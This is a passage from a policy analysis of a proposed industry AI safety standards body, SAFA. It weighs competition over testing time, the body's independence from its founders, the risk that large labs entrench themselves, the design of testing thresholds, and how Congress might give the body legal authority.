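Meta's refusal still weakens the others' plan. If SAFA asked its members to spend a month on testing before each release, a non-member could use that month to attract their customers. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the time between generations of models "is measured in weeks". For a developer that released a model every eight weeks, a 30-day review would take more than half of that time. The developer could make other preparations during the review, but a competitor that skipped it would still gain time.

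### Speed, expertise and entrenchment

Supporters of an industry body argue that it could keep pace with the technology. Congress can take years to amend a law, whereas a standards body could withdraw a useless benchmark within a quarter. It could also offer salaries closer to what developers pay, and those companies employ most of the people who know how to test frontier models.

Another attraction of SAFA is that it would be independent of politicians. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued that AI companies need independent standards and audits rather than a regulator controlled by the White House. The June freeze on Anthropic's models gives this argument some weight. But SAFA might not be independent of its founders, who would choose its first leaders and presumably pay them. An outside majority on the board would help, as would funding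 commitments that a founder could not cancel after a bad test result.

Critics fear the leading companies would use SAFA to protect their position. Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, said Amodei's November proposals would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but a business with many small custom models cannot.

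AI Central applied the argument to the accord, writing that if Congress later turned the four layers into law, the signatories would already comply, while smaller developers would have to build the same teams and committees from scratch. The article exaggerated in claiming that all six signatories had publicly demanded more than they signed, since Meta and Nvidia had opposed new rules. Its point about compliance is stronger, because Amodei, at least, openly wants legislation.

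Hassabis tried to avoid this problem by exempting models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. That would protect small developers, but it creates a safety problem because he also wanted the body to update its thresholds as models improved. Suppose a model that can help design a dangerous virus counts as frontier this year. If better models push the threshold up, a start-up could release a model with the same ability next year without a test. Hassabis warned that such abilities might be available in open models within 18 months.

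SAFA could solve this with two thresholds. A rising threshold would determine which companies funded it and followed its general standards, while a fixed one, based on particular dangers, would determine which models needed testing. Small developers would then need tests only when a model approached a dangerous ability, and the larger members could cover the cost. The larger members would have a reason to pay because the public would probably blame the whole industry for a disaster caused by a small company's model.

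A person involved with the Frontier Model Forum's work was sceptical for a different reason. 李 reported that this person thought companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating new organisations, without solving the problem. SAFA's tasks do overlap with the Forum's, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Forum. The case for a second organisation is strongest if SAFA can assess companies and publish the results, which the Forum's confidential channel is badly suited to do.

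### What Congress could add

A law could supply some of the authority that SAFA lacks. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that were before members of Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Such a regulator could adopt SAFA's tests, or accept reports only from auditors SAFA had qualified. Developers would then have to follow SAFA's standards whether or not they joined.

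Congress could also give the work to others. A commentary in Fortune (2026) praised one of the bills, the FRONTIER Act, for putting oversight outside the developers instead of in an industry-run body. It predicted that the bill would create a market for independent verification, much as company law did for financial audits. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so verifiers would still need a standard to check companies against. SAFA could write one, although independent verifiers might reasonably prefer a standard from someone else.

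Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, proposes that the government do the checking at first, because a market of private verifiers does not yet exist. Private verifiers could take over gradually, but only with government approval, and officials would keep the power to act when the verifiers failed.

Congress might have to keep government officials involved in SAFA's decisions. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution limits how far a private organisation can use government power without supervision. If Congress let SAFA keep a model off the market, the developer could make the same argument. If that argument succeeded, a regulator would have to review SAFA's decisions, often within days, and would need experts able to challenge them. Some of SAFA's planners doubt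 that the government has enough such experts.
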